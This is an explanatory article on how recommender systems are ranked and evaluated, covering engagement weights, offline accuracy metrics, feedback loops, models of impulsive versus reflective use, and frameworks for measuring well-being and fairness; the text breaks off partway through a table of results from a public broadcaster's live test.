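# Evaluating Recommender Systems by Their Effects on People: Fairness, Explanations, Health and Well-Being

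## How recommender systems work and how they are usually scored

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person, usually by predicting how they will respond. The items can be posts, videos, products, recipes, songs or news stories. Jannach and Bauer (2020), in *Escaping the McNamara Fallacy*, say these systems came into wide commercial use in the late 1990s, with Amazon among the early adopters. Recommender systems now select much of what people see on social networks, streaming services and shopping sites.

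To decide whether a new version of a recommender is better than the old one, researchers have mostly used accuracy metrics, which score how well a system predicts or ranks the items a person went on to choose or rate highly. Companies also look at engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, shares, comments and viewing time. Neither measures what happens to the person afterwards, so a growing body of work tries to judge recommenders by their fairness, the quality of their explanations, and their effects on health, well-being and society. Both the case for this approach and its difficulty depend on how recommenders produce a list and what the usual scores measure.

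### From a pool of posts to an ordered list

X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it published much of the code behind its For You feed in 2023 and again in 2026. When a user opens the app, the software first narrows a huge number of posts to a smaller set of candidates. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that the 2023 system gathered roughly 1,500 candidates per request, about half of them from accounts the user followed and the rest from other accounts.

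A model then predicts how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each candidate post, such as liking it, replying to it, muting its author or reporting it. The model learned to make these predictions from records of what users did with earlier posts. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose writer read X's August 2026 code with the help of AI, reports about sixty predictions per post.

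To rank posts, the software combines the sixty predictions for each post into one score. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has set and adds up the results. Suppose a small social network predicts only three actions and gives a like a weight of 1, a reply a weight of 10 and a click on "hide this post" a weight of −50. The table below shows the scores for three posts with invented probabilities, and its last column recalculates the scores with the reply weight cut to 4.

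| Post | Like | Reply | Hide | Score (reply weight 10) | Score (reply weight 4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| A quarrel about parking | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| An article on local history | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

For the quarrel, the first sum is 0.05 × 1 + 0.06 × 10 − 0.004 × 50 = 0.45, which puts it at the top of the feed. With the lower reply weight, it drops to the bottom, even though none of the predictions have changed. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* notes that X similarly cut its reply weight from 13.5 to 5.0 in the weights it published in August 2026.

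These weights multiply the predicted probability that one viewer will act, and the formula contains no count of likes or reports already received. People often misread the weights as exchange rates. After the August release, for example, a claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes, because the code gives a report a weight of -234 and a like a weight of 0.5. Reports are rare, so their predicted probability is tiny and needs a large weight to affect the order at all. JOPR also describes several corrections that X applies after the sum. For instance, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and a post from an account the user does not follow keeps 75%. The user finally sees about 35 posts, and whatever the user does with them becomes training data for the next round.

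Other platforms follow the same template but count different things. According to *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), by Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, Facebook used a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments, while YouTube ranked by expected watch time. Narayanan explains that companies rely on engagement because they have no good way to tell how showing one post to one user at one moment affects goals such as user loyalty and advertising revenue. They can, however, record clicks and likes on each item immediately.

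Engagement is therefore a proxy, a quantity measured in place of the one that matters. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them, and uploaders responded with misleading or sexualised thumbnails. A click counted the same even if the viewer regretted it after ten seconds, so YouTube switched to another proxy, watch time.

### Offline tests, user studies and live experiments

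The easiest way to evaluate a recommender is an offline test, which needs only a record of past behaviour and no live users. Jannach and Bauer describe the standard set-up. A researcher takes a table of the ratings users have given to items and hides some of them. An algorithm learns from the rest and predicts the hidden ratings. The researcher then measures the error, often as the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. If the hidden ratings are 4 and 2 stars and the predictions are 4.5 and 3, the errors are 0.5 and 1, and the RMSE is √0.625, or about 0.79 stars.

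However, users receive lists. Amatriain, Castells and colleagues argued in the preface to a 2012 workshop that a metric should reflect which items the system selects, since nobody sees the numbers behind the selection. Two list-based metrics are now common.

Precision at k is the share of the first k items that are relevant, where "relevant" usually means that the person chose them or rated them highly in the hidden data. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) also accounts for position. An item at position i contributes its relevance divided by log₂(i + 1), so the same item contributes less when it is lower in the list. The sum of these contributions is the discounted cumulative gain. NDCG is this sum divided by the sum for the best possible order, which gives a number between 0 and 1.

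Take a viewer whose hidden data contain exactly three films that the viewer chose, and a system that places them first, third and fourth in a list of five:

| Position | Relevant? | Discount, 1 / log₂(i + 1) | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | yes | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | no | 0.631 | 0 |
| 3 | yes | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 4 | yes | 0.431 | 0.431 |
| 5 | no | 0.387 | 0 |

Precision at 5 is 3/5, or 0.60, and precision at 3 is 2/3. The credits add up to 1.931. The best order would put the three films in the top three places, for a sum of 1.000 + 0.631 + 0.500 = 2.131, so NDCG is 1.931 / 2.131, or about 0.91. If the system had put the same films third, fourth and fifth, precision at 5 would still be 0.60, but NDCG would fall to about 0.62.

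Anyone with the dataset can repeat an offline test, and Jannach and Adomavicius, in *Recommendations with a Purpose* (2016), credit the shared format with giving the field a common vocabulary and a clear set of problems. But an offline test cannot show how people would respond to a new list of recommendations.

Researchers can also run user studies, in which they recruit people, show them recommendations, and ask what they think or watch what they do. Participants can judge items that don't appear in any log, and they can explain why a list is bad. These studies are slow and usually small, and people may not behave as they would at home when they rate recommendations for a researcher. *Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (Herlocker, Konstan and colleagues, 2004) already covered user-based evaluation of the whole system as well as accuracy metrics.

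The remaining method is a randomised experiment on live users, which companies call an A/B test. The company randomly assigns some users to the old version and others to the new, then compares the two groups. If each group is large enough, a clear difference between them is hard to explain by anything except the change in the software. The company generally compares outcomes it already records. Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute lists session length, engagement and return visits per day as typical targets, because they represent attention that the company can sell to advertisers. Most academics do not have a platform, so they cannot run these experiments.

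### Why researchers came to doubt accuracy

In 2006 Netflix offered a million-dollar prize in a contest to improve its predictions of customers' ratings. The same year, *Being accurate is not enough* (McNee, Riedl and Konstan, 2006) argued that the field's focus on accuracy was misguided and had even done harm. Its central point was that the recommendations that score best on standard metrics are sometimes not the most useful, and it called for evaluation centred on the user. The paper describes its own arguments as informal.

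Jannach and Bauer give the example of a shop that correctly predicts that a customer wants a product, when the customer was going to buy it anyway. Recommending the product adds nothing and takes up a place where something else might have sold, but an offline test counts the recommendation as a success.

There is also a limit to how accurate any system can be, because people who rate the same film twice often give it two different ratings. Suppose that each rating is a settled opinion plus a random error with a standard deviation of half a star. A system that predicted every settled opinion exactly would still have an RMSE of about 0.5, because it could not predict the random error. Researchers call this limit the "magic barrier". Near it, an improvement in the second decimal place may only reflect a good fit to the noise in one dataset. A related term, the "accuracy barrier", refers to the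 broader observation that better offline scores do not necessarily bring a better experience. Another problem is that RMSE treats the steps between star ratings as equal, although the step from two stars to three may not mean as much to a person as the step from four to five.

The field still relied on the numbers that were easiest to obtain. Jannach and Bauer called this habit a McNamara fallacy, after Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense whom critics accused of running the Vietnam War by such numbers. They examined 117 papers on recommender systems from two large AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, in 2018 and 2019, and found that more than 92% relied entirely on offline experiments. Almost three in four papers did so at RecSys, the specialist conference, even though it explicitly invites user-centred work.

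The count shows what researchers do but not whether it matters. For evidence that it does, Jannach and Bauer cite several studies, including Netflix's own account of its recommender, in which offline results poorly predicted how well an algorithm worked in practice. They also point to work suggesting that some reported gains came from comparing a new method with badly tuned old ones. They don't dismiss complex models, which YouTube and others have reported deploying successfully. But those reports usually include little about what the new system replaced or how it scored offline, so readers can't tell from them whether the offline score was a good guide.

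Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) renewed the complaint in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, which takes its title from a 2011 blog post by Xavier Amatriain. They argue that the field has replaced RMSE with precision and NDCG but kept its assumptions, and that researchers are still fitting historical data. They cite a review of papers from 2017 to 2022 that were specifically about evaluation. Even among these, 32% used a single metric and over 70% used three or fewer. Different software packages can also give noticeably different results for the same algorithm with matching settings, and some of these differences are larger than the improvements that papers report. The paper is a polemic and contains no new experiment. Its most serious criticism concerns the data, and would apply even if every researcher tuned and reported everything correctly.

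### Testing a system on behaviour it helped to produce

People can only click on what a recommender shows them. Suppose a recipe site showed users a lentil soup 900 times and a fish stew 100 times. Users like the two equally and click on each 10% of the time, so the log has 90 clicks for the soup and 10 for the stew. A new algorithm that ranks the soup far above the stew will do well at predicting clicks held back from this log. If the site adopts that algorithm, the soup gets even more exposure and the next log is more lopsided. In this feedback loop, the system shapes the behaviour later used to train and test it.

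Off-policy evaluation is a family of methods that try to correct this distortion. The simplest divides each item's clicks by the share of the time that the old system showed it. The soup's 90 clicks divided by 0.9 give 100, and the stew's 10 divided by 0.1 also give 100, so the two correctly come out equal. The calculation doesn't work for a chickpea curry that the old system never showed, because its clicks and its exposure are both zero. Said and colleagues consider this the central problem, because much of a recommender's purpose is to find good things that a person has not come across. New judgements from users or experts would help, but Said and colleagues think they would be hard to collect on a large scale.

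The loop also makes the effects of a live system hard to work out from its code. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, Narayanan warned against assuming that doubling a post's score doubles its reach, since reach depends on how users react and how the software then responds to them. In his simulation of a post spreading through a network, making users 10% less likely to see the post hardly changed its reach, but making them 20% less likely to see it cut its reach tenfold.

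### What a score stands for

Construct validity is the degree to which a metric measures what its name says it does, and better data doesn't guarantee it. Jannach and Adomavicius discuss a common diversity metric that uses catalogue information to average how different the items in a list are from one another. A list of films from five genres would score well, but if viewers see five versions of the same gloomy story, the metric has poor construct validity as a measure of variety. Researchers can only find out by asking viewers or running a live test, which Jannach and Adomavicius urge them to do whenever they introduce a new metric. They are similarly cautious about NDCG, because a better ranking by that measure doesn't guarantee that people will use a service more or be more satisfied with it.

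Satisfaction with a list also differs from a downstream outcome, which is a change in a person's life or in society that follows from what the system recommended. For example, a video service may correctly predict that a viewer will start another episode at midnight. The offline test counts a hit and total watch time rises by fifty minutes, but neither measure shows whether the viewer slept fifty minutes less.

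## The case for measuring effects on people, and the objections

People who want companies to measure how recommenders affect users' lives usually begin by arguing that what a person does can differ from what they would choose on reflection. A viewer who starts another episode at midnight may be glad of it the next morning or may have meant to be asleep by eleven, but the watch time is the same either way. They also argue that some harms fall on people who never use the service, that small effects add up over many users, and that companies sacrifice outcomes they don't measure to improve the ones they do.

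Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), a group of academics and staff of Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC, point out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that people's choices can differ from their preferences because of cognitive biases, missing information, coercion or low expectations. For instance, a job seeker may click on badly paid jobs because they have never seen a better one.

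### The inversion problem

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023) describe the general form of this difficulty in *The Inversion Problem*. An inversion problem arises when the real goal depends on a mental state, such as a preference, that the data do not contain, so someone has to infer it from behaviour. The authors compare this to sonar, where a submarine crew measures only the time an echo takes to return and needs physics to convert that time into a distance. Interpreting clicks also requires a psychological theory, but this is easy to forget because a click looks as if it already means "I like this".

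Their main example is an imaginary smart pantry that restocks a kitchen by observing what its owner eats. It reliably reorders milk. But the owner can't resist Doritos, and has settled on keeping only a few small bags in the house. Since every bag gets eaten, the pantry orders more bags and larger ones. More data would improve its forecast of how many crisps the owner will eat, without revealing that the owner wishes to eat fewer. Giving the software several goals to balance would not help either, because the owner's wish is not in the data. An engineer can trade journey time against fuel because the data include both.

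Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite an audit of Facebook as evidence from a real system. In the United States, the main feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower than posts by friends of the user's own race, even after the auditors accounted for interest in the content. In India, the feed ranked Muslim friends' posts lower for Hindu users. Yet when asked which posts they wanted to see, participants valued posts from the two groups about equally.

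Two findings fit the explanation that the feed had learned from quick, automatic clicks. The same pattern did not appear in Facebook's friend suggestions, where people choose more deliberately, and time pressure seemed to increase the bias in a laboratory experiment. These findings are some evidence against the objection that people were hiding their prejudices in surveys.

### A model with an impulsive and a reflective self

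Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, expressed the argument as a mathematical model. They assume a company that wants only to benefit its users but can observe only their behaviour, so any harm in the model comes from misreading that behaviour, not from greed.

A user looks at items one after another. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next without thinking. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, knowing how visits tend to go. The model has four quantities:

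- v̄ is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
- W is the value of what the user could otherwise do in the time one item takes.
- q, the "span", is the chance after each item that the reflective self still wants more.
- p, the "moreishness", is the chance that an item draws the impulsive self on to another.

Until the reflective self has had enough, the user views 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v̄ − W from each. After that, further items are worth nothing, but the user is stuck for as long as each one appeals to the impulsive self. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs W. So:

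Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net gain = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net gain would be negative, the user stays away. Now take W = 1, v̄ = 3 and q = 0.8, and let the company make its content more and more moreish:

| Moreishness p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
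| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | none | none | 0 | 0 (a visit would bring −1.5) |

Sessions get longer as p rises to 10/11, where the user views 15 items and has no net gain. If p rises any further, the user quits, so engagement is highest just before the company loses the user. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the setting with the most engagement leaves the user with zero net gain.

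Suppose the company instead finds material that holds the reflective self's interest for longer, raising q to 8/9 with p at zero. Sessions again last 9 items, but the net gain is 18, compared with 6 in the table's third row. An A/B test that records only session length can't distinguish these two changes. It also wouldn't detect an improvement in v̄, which doesn't appear in the formula for session length.

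But engagement is sometimes a good guide. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximising it leaves users only slightly worse off if no available content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. For example, suppose p never exceeds 0.05, average values stay within 0.1 of 3, and the best feed for the user lasts five items. Their formula then limits the user's loss to about 1.2, out of a possible gain of about 10. They compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling, and moreish content to a bowl of crisps.

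Engagement can be misleading even without an impulsive self, because a long series of instructional videos may keep people watching longer than the single short one that would have solved their problem. Some moreish content is also more enjoyable, so the least moreish feed isn't always the best. The model is purely theoretical. It proves that longer sessions can come with smaller gains, but doesn't measure how often they do on any real service.

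### Other people, large numbers and missing figures

The model has only one user in it, but recommendations also affect people who never open the app. Stray and colleagues mention systems that send crowds to a formerly obscure place, or encourage purchases that damage the environment. Residents who don't use the app leave no clicks in the log, so a company could solve the inversion problem completely for its users and still not know how the crowds affect those residents.

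An invented example illustrates the argument from large numbers. Suppose well-being scores follow a bell curve, and doctors worry about anyone more than two standard deviations below the average. (The standard deviation measures how much people differ.) About 2.28% of people are below that line. If a feed lowers everyone's score by 0.02 standard deviations, hardly anyone will notice, but the share rises to about 2.39%. Among 100 million users, that is roughly 110,000 more people. Small benefits scale up in the same way, and so do measurement errors. A survey that underestimated everyone's score by 0.02 standard deviations would wrongly place about 110,000 people below the line.

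Another argument for measuring effects on people is that companies can overlook unmeasured effects when they make decisions. If a team proposes a change that raises watch time by 1% and nobody knows how it affects sleep, the discussion proceeds as if it had no effect. Deliberate improvements can be lost in the same way. Stray and colleagues warn that if a news service made its recommendations more politically diverse, later changes by other teams could undo the gain unless someone kept measuring it.

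Jannach, Said and colleagues (2024), in *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)*, want researchers to go beyond preventing harm. They contrast two social networks. One ranks posts by engagement, and when hateful posts turn out to attract comments, the company limits them to protect its reputation. The other is designed from the start to balance political viewpoints and reduce polarisation, and may well make money from its reputation for balance. Only the second is "for good" in their sense, because social benefit is part of its main purpose. Their examples come from health, education, personal development, politics and the environment.

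Jannach and colleagues argue that such systems need experts from the relevant field, tests with real people and long follow-up. For example, a course recommender that steers students towards easy courses will look successful at exam time, and the gaps in their education will only show later. But they found no user studies or interdisciplinary work among the 65 recommender papers presented from 2022 to 2024 at SIGIR, a leading conference on information retrieval. They admit that the research they want is slower and fits badly with computer science's fast publication culture. *The 2nd Workshop on Human-Centered Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar call, inviting papers on measures such as trust and emotion.

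However, a system's good purpose is not evidence that it has a good effect. For example, Jannach and colleagues' survey includes a system that uses wearable sensors to suggest ways of becoming happy again, but nobody had yet evaluated it with real users.

### Monitoring, conditions of release and optimisation

These arguments support different policies. Someone who accepts them could want a company to monitor well-being, to make it a condition of releasing a change, or to optimise for it directly. Stray and colleagues list three matching uses of survey answers: tracking real-world outcomes, judging A/B tests and choosing what to recommend.

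The video service could monitor sleep by asking a random sample of users each month how they have been sleeping. The inversion problem is enough to justify this, since a company that can't tell valuable content from merely moreish content by session length needs another source of information. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to make this distinction. If changes that raise engagement also raise reported satisfaction, the company can keep relying on its plentiful behavioural data. If reported satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too moreish.

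The service might refuse to launch a new autoplay feature unless an A/B test shows that users lose no more than two minutes of sleep a night. Sleep would then be a guardrail metric, a measure that must not get worse by more than a set amount. The arguments about harm to outsiders and small losses across many users support this stronger policy, because users won't leave over two minutes of sleep, and people who never joined can't leave. Unlike a monthly report, it also prevents a team from launching a feature that raises watch time but breaches the sleep limit. But the service needs a measure precise enough to detect the loss, and somebody has to set the limit.

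To optimise directly, the service would predict how each video affects a user's sleep and rank videos accordingly. Companies already do something similar with item-level surveys, which are short questions about a single recommended item. Facebook has asked users whether posts were worth their time, and both Facebook and YouTube have trained models on survey answers to predict how users would respond. This is still far from optimising for well-being over months or years, which Stray and colleagues count among the field's open problems.

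The RS4Good proposal points towards optimising recommenders for their effects on people. So does a remark by Stray and colleagues that every ranking needs a positive goal, since telling a news recommender to avoid false stories doesn't settle which true ones it should show. The inversion problem gives optimisation much weaker support, because a predicted survey answer is another proxy. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to lose its meaning once people use it as a target. Kleinberg and colleagues think regretted time is useful for diagnosis, for example, but point out that a company could reduce it to zero by driving all its users away.

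### Is behaviour better evidence than opinion?

Defenders of engagement can answer that what people say they want is unreliable evidence. People tell researchers that they want documentaries and then watch quiz shows. Survey answers vary with the wording and with what respondents think sounds respectable, and Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, a report on a 2020 workshop for researchers and platform staff, adds that some kinds of people answer far more often than others. Watching takes more commitment than answering a question, and everyone who uses the service supplies the data. Someone who has opened an app every day for five years has also had many chances to reconsider, and ranking by engagement tends to raise retention, the share of users who come back.

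Much of this holds in the two-selves model. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, so everyone who opens it expects to gain something. But the gain may be tiny, as it is for the user in the table who views 14 items. People who return prefer the app to no app, but another ranking might still serve them better. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore recommend looking at how many people visit as well as how long they stay, because longer sessions among fewer visitors suggest moreish content. Some visits also begin before the reflective self has made a choice, for example when someone follows a friend's link to a video.

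People's stated opinions are an imperfect measure of what they want, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan accept that nobody can measure true preferences, but they think a partial correction is still worth having. For example, eye-tracking studies of web search showed that people click on the top results partly because they are at the top. Engineers could then allow for this when interpreting clicks, without knowing everything in the searcher's mind. A modest survey can similarly help them interpret behaviour on a feed, which is a good reason to monitor feeds with surveys, but not to replace behavioural data altogether.

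### Who decides what is good for people?

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that a person's reflective self is the real one, but that is a value judgement. Someone who planned to spend the evening reading Dante and laughed at cat videos instead may have had a better evening. A company that ranks content by its own idea of a good life imposes that idea on all its users, most of whom never asked for advice.

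However, companies have no neutral ranking to return to. X's staff decided how much a reply should count, and their decision reordered everyone's feed. Companies also cannot simply leave the choice to users. Workshop participants who ran recommenders told Partnership on AI that only one or two per cent of their users ever adjusted a control, so nearly everyone keeps the default settings.

The charge of paternalism hardly applies to monitoring, because asking people how they slept takes no choice away from them. It also doesn't apply to limits that prevent harm to people other than the user. It is strongest against designers who optimise for an outcome they chose themselves, such as greener travel for someone who only wanted the quickest route. Jannach and colleagues suggest asking users to state their goals, as the developers of one podcast recommender did.

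This doesn't help when the user's stated goal is dangerous. Stray and colleagues imagine a case in which a user asks for diet videos, the system can infer that the user has an eating disorder, and research has shown that such videos make people with eating disorders worse. They ask whether the company may, or even must, refuse the request, but they don't answer the question.

### Can anyone trace well-being to a feed?

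Mood and sleep also depend on work, money, illness and family, and most people use several platforms at once, so the effect of any one platform is hard to isolate. If heavy users of an app are more depressed, the app may be the cause, or depressed people may spend more time on it. Stray and colleagues think it will often be impossible to tell how a platform has affected a particular person, because nobody can observe that person's life without it.

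A company can use an A/B test to learn whether a change affects users' well-being without accounting for everything else that affects it, because random assignment spreads other influences, such as job losses and illness, about evenly over both groups. Partnership on AI describes a method from an engineering standard, IEEE 7010, that compares users before and after a change with people who don't use the product. This gives weaker evidence than a random split among users, because non-users may differ from users in many ways.

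Random assignment resolves the objection for groups, which is enough for monitoring or a release condition. Personal optimisation requires an estimate of how a particular video will affect a particular viewer, which comparing averages cannot provide.

### Will companies choose the measure that flatters them?

Well-being has no agreed definition, so a company could choose measures that favor its product. It could ask about mood right after a funny clip and never ask about sleep, or survey only the people who have stayed. It could also try many measures and report the ones that improved. Suppose a change has no effect, and the company tests it on twenty unrelated measures, counting an improvement as real if chance alone would produce one at least that large no more than 2.5% of the time. The probability of at least one apparent improvement is then 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Publishing a well-being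 score of this kind might be worse than publishing none, because it would give the product a good reputation it hadn't earned.

Companies choose their engagement measures too, so the problem isn't unique to well-being, but a company could use a reassuring well-being score to defend itself to a regulator. Naming the measures before the test and publishing every result would remove much of the freedom to choose, as would using questions that governments already ask. Partnership on AI cites the OECD's Better Life Index, which combines crime rates with surveys on whether people feel safe walking alone at night, but warns that such measures are too general for many AI systems.

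Stray and colleagues say that operators may have a conflict of interest when they choose which figures to disclose, and suggest outside audits and a say for the people affected. They cite a recommender that matches surplus supermarket food with volunteer drivers and food banks. Representatives of the groups involved helped set its ranking rules. This is harder to arrange for a global platform, which would first have to decide whom to invite, than for a food charity, which can get most of the interested parties into one room.

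## Deciding what to measure, for whom and over what time

A company that names its measures before a test can't pick the flattering ones afterwards, but somebody first has to work out which measures to name. Researchers and standards bodies have proposed several procedures for this. An evaluator who combined them would make seven decisions, in roughly this order:

1. Who might the recommender affect? For a short-video service, that includes viewers, the people who make the videos, residents of the places where they film, and society more broadly.
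2. What benefit or harm might each group experience? Teenagers might lose sleep, for example.
3. What exactly does that mean? "Losing sleep" could mean fewer hours asleep on school nights or more time lying awake.
4. Which instrument will measure it: a survey question, a diary, a wristband or the service's own logs?
5. Whose results will count, and which subgroups need separate figures?
6. How long will the measurement go on, and how often will it happen?
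7. Which results would count as good, bad or undecided?

The order of these decisions matters because evaluators who start with the easiest measure tend to let it define the goal. A company that already logs minutes watched after midnight may report a fall in them as better sleep, even if viewers have only switched to another app. Evaluators can still revise earlier decisions, for instance when interviews about harms reveal a group that nobody had listed, but they should stop before the results arrive.

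### Why nobody can measure "healthy use"

The managers of Minnow, a hypothetical short-video service, announce that they want to promote healthy use. Nearly everyone agrees with the goal, but the staff disagree about what it means. One group defines healthy use as watching for less than an hour a day, another as not watching after 11 p.m., and a third as not regretting the time the next day. The table applies these definitions to three users.

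| User | Under an hour | Not after 11 p.m. | No regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A nurse who happily watches 90 minutes of cookery after a late shift | fails | fails | passes |
| A student who watches for 50 minutes at lunch instead of revising, and regrets it | passes | passes | fails |
| A 15-year-old who watches 40 minutes of extreme dieting tips after school and is glad of them | passes | passes | passes |

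The definitions give different results for the nurse and the student, and all of them pass the 15-year-old, whom most parents would worry about most. The staff disagree about what the phrase means, and a bigger sample won't resolve that. They need to replace the phrase with narrower goals, such as "teenagers sleep no less on school nights" and "fewer users regret the time they spent". They can check a written definition by giving it to two analysts with the same records and seeing whether both classify the users the same way.

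Facebook narrowed a vague goal in a similar way. *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) reconstructs the episode from public statements. In December 2017, Facebook researchers wrote that interacting with friends can be good for people, while passively scrolling may make them feel worse. The next month, Mark Zuckerberg mentioned well-being and then gave product teams the goal of more "meaningful social interactions", which the company measured by surveying a panel of users. But the link between these interactions and well-being rested on earlier research, and Stray found no published results on whether users became more satisfied with their lives or felt more connected.

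### What the published frameworks add

*Evaluating Recommender Systems* (Zangerle and Bauer, 2022) presents the Framework for EValuating Recommender systems (FEVR), which is based on existing literature. An evaluator using FEVR first sets the objectives: the overall goal, the stakeholders, and the properties of the system to examine. The evaluator then chooses a hypothesis, a type of experiment (offline test, user study or live test), the data and the metrics. The framework is most helpful for decisions 4 to 6. Zangerle and Bauer call it an overview of potentially relevant choices and don't require all of them, so a team could follow it carefully and still measure only clicks.

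*De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) gives much more guidance on decisions 1 to 3. It distinguishes six kinds of stakeholder. On a music service, these would be the listeners, the artists, the company itself, "upstream" people such as songwriters, "downstream" people such as concert-venue owners, and third parties such as regulators. The evaluator interviews or surveys each group until no new values come up, turns the values into goals and then metrics, and, if necessary, combines the metrics into one score. To check the metrics, the stakeholders also look at computed results and judge whether high scores go with good outcomes.

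One of their hypothetical examples concerns an artist who wants to build an audience. They define the existing audience as people who play the artist's songs more than a set number of times a month. The metric is the number of other listeners who receive a recommendation for the artist and play the whole song, divided by the size of the existing audience. An artist with 50 fans and 20 new listeners scores 0.4, and a star with a million fans and 100,000 new listeners scores 0.1. A beginner with no fans has no score because the formula divides by zero, a problem that artists would probably notice quickly if they checked the metric.

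A recommender of school materials is another example of why a plausible metric needs checking. Burke and colleagues suggest correlating students' final grades with the share of their activity that consists of accepting recommendations. Their printed formula inverts this fraction. Even with the formula corrected, the correlation could be high either because the recommendations are good or because diligent students, who would have passed anyway, accept more of them.

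Their paper grew out of a seminar of 41 people from 16 countries, held in May 2024 at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science meetings. Bauer, Said and Zangerle (2024) report in *Evaluation Perspectives of Recommender Systems* that another working group there concentrated on time. The group described a system that recommends ways to save energy. In a short test, an enthusiast who clicks on everything in the first week and then loses interest will look better than a cautious user who changes their habits over a year. The group wants researchers to collect data for months or years, to record what the system displayed as well as what users did, and to survey users' attitudes at regular intervals. It also proposed that reviewers assess the design of long or expensive studies before the studies begin, as they do for registered reports in medicine and psychology.

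Stray is more concerned with what the company does with a measure. In his process, a company identifies and involves the affected community, chooses a metric with its members, and makes it a target for managers, an objective for the algorithm, or both. The company then evaluates the outcome and adapts. He wants metrics to change over time, because people learn to game them and the world changes. The Dagstuhl group seems to advise the opposite: "If you want to measure change, do not change the measure." A company can follow both pieces of advice by updating the signal that ranks videos while asking users the same outcome question throughout. If it has to replace that question, it can ask the old and new versions side by side for a few months.

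The engineering body IEEE published a well-being standard, IEEE 7010, in May 2020. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), who helped write the standard, explain in their paper *IEEE 7010* that it is a "recommended practice", which sets out what organisations should do but doesn't require it. An organisation that follows it considers intended and unintended users, talks to the people affected, and builds a dashboard of indicators from areas such as health, work, community and the environment. For each indicator, it records the source, the reason for choosing it and any changes to the wording. It then collects data before introducing the product and repeatedly afterwards. The indicators come from established research, but many of them, such as a national unemployment rate, describe whole countries and won't show how a video service affected its users.

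*Sustainability Evaluation Metrics for Recommender Systems* (Felfernig, Garber and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for environmental, social and economic sustainability. They include the average carbon footprint of recommended items, the share of recommendations that reviewers have flagged as harmful, the share from local businesses, and a health-improvement score that compares users with non-users. The formulas are easy to calculate, but the data are often missing. Suppose a shop recommends 1,000 products, of which 100 have a green label and 300 are known not to be green, and there is no information on the other 600. The formula gives a green rate of 10%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 10% to 70%. Felfernig and colleagues therefore suggest also reporting the share of items whose status is known, which here is 40%.

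| Framework | Evidence of use | What it leaves to the evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FEVR (Zangerle and Bauer) | Organises methods from earlier evaluations | Which goals deserve measuring |
| Multistakeholder evaluation (Burke and colleagues) | Three hypothetical examples | Who has the final say when groups disagree |
| Long-term impact (Bauer and colleagues) | Cites a few user studies, lasting about six to twelve weeks | Which short-term signs predict effects over years |
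| Community well-being process (Stray) | Two company cases, with no public record of consulting users | How a platform with billions of users can consult them |
| IEEE 7010 (Schiff and colleagues) | Hypothetical cases; Stray found no published before-and-after comparison with non-users in 2020 | How large a change matters |
| Sustainability metrics (Felfernig and colleagues) | Formulas without a trial | Where to get reliable labels, and how to trade goals off |

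Some groups plan to use IEEE 7010. AI-ALOE, an institute that develops AI for education, states in *AI Ethics* that it will follow the standard, and IEEE's *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative* is preparing guides and pilot projects based on it. But no published trial has yet shown that teams who follow any of the six frameworks make better decisions than teams who don't.

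### Turning a broadcaster's mission into numbers

Public broadcasters have had more practice than most at deciding what to measure, because they have legal missions that clicks don't measure. ZDF, one of Germany's national broadcasters, must provide education, information and culture and respect diversity of opinion. In a set of slides, Grün (2023) turned this mission into four questions about how much of the catalogue the system recommends, how often it recommends niche content, how varied the recommendations are, and how often they fall outside a person's known interests.

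ARD, a larger German public broadcaster, tested similar metrics on live users. In *Balanced Public Service Media Recommendation Trade-offs with a Light Carbon Footprint*, Hauck, Huber and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 109,318 registered users among five sources of recommendations for two weeks. Three were algorithms: a neural network, matrix factorisation, and a simpler "nearest-neighbour" method that finds videos with similar audiences. The other two were random videos and selections from a fixed list of highlights chosen by editors. The table gives the share of the catalogue recommended to at least one user (coverage), a diversity score based on catalogue data, the share of recommendations from the most popular 2% of videos, and the average share of a video that people played.

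| Source | Coverage | Diversity | Popular videos | Share played |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 100% | 0.71 | 44.5% | 36.8% |
| Editors' list | 3.6% | 0.64 | 98.0% | 32.7% |
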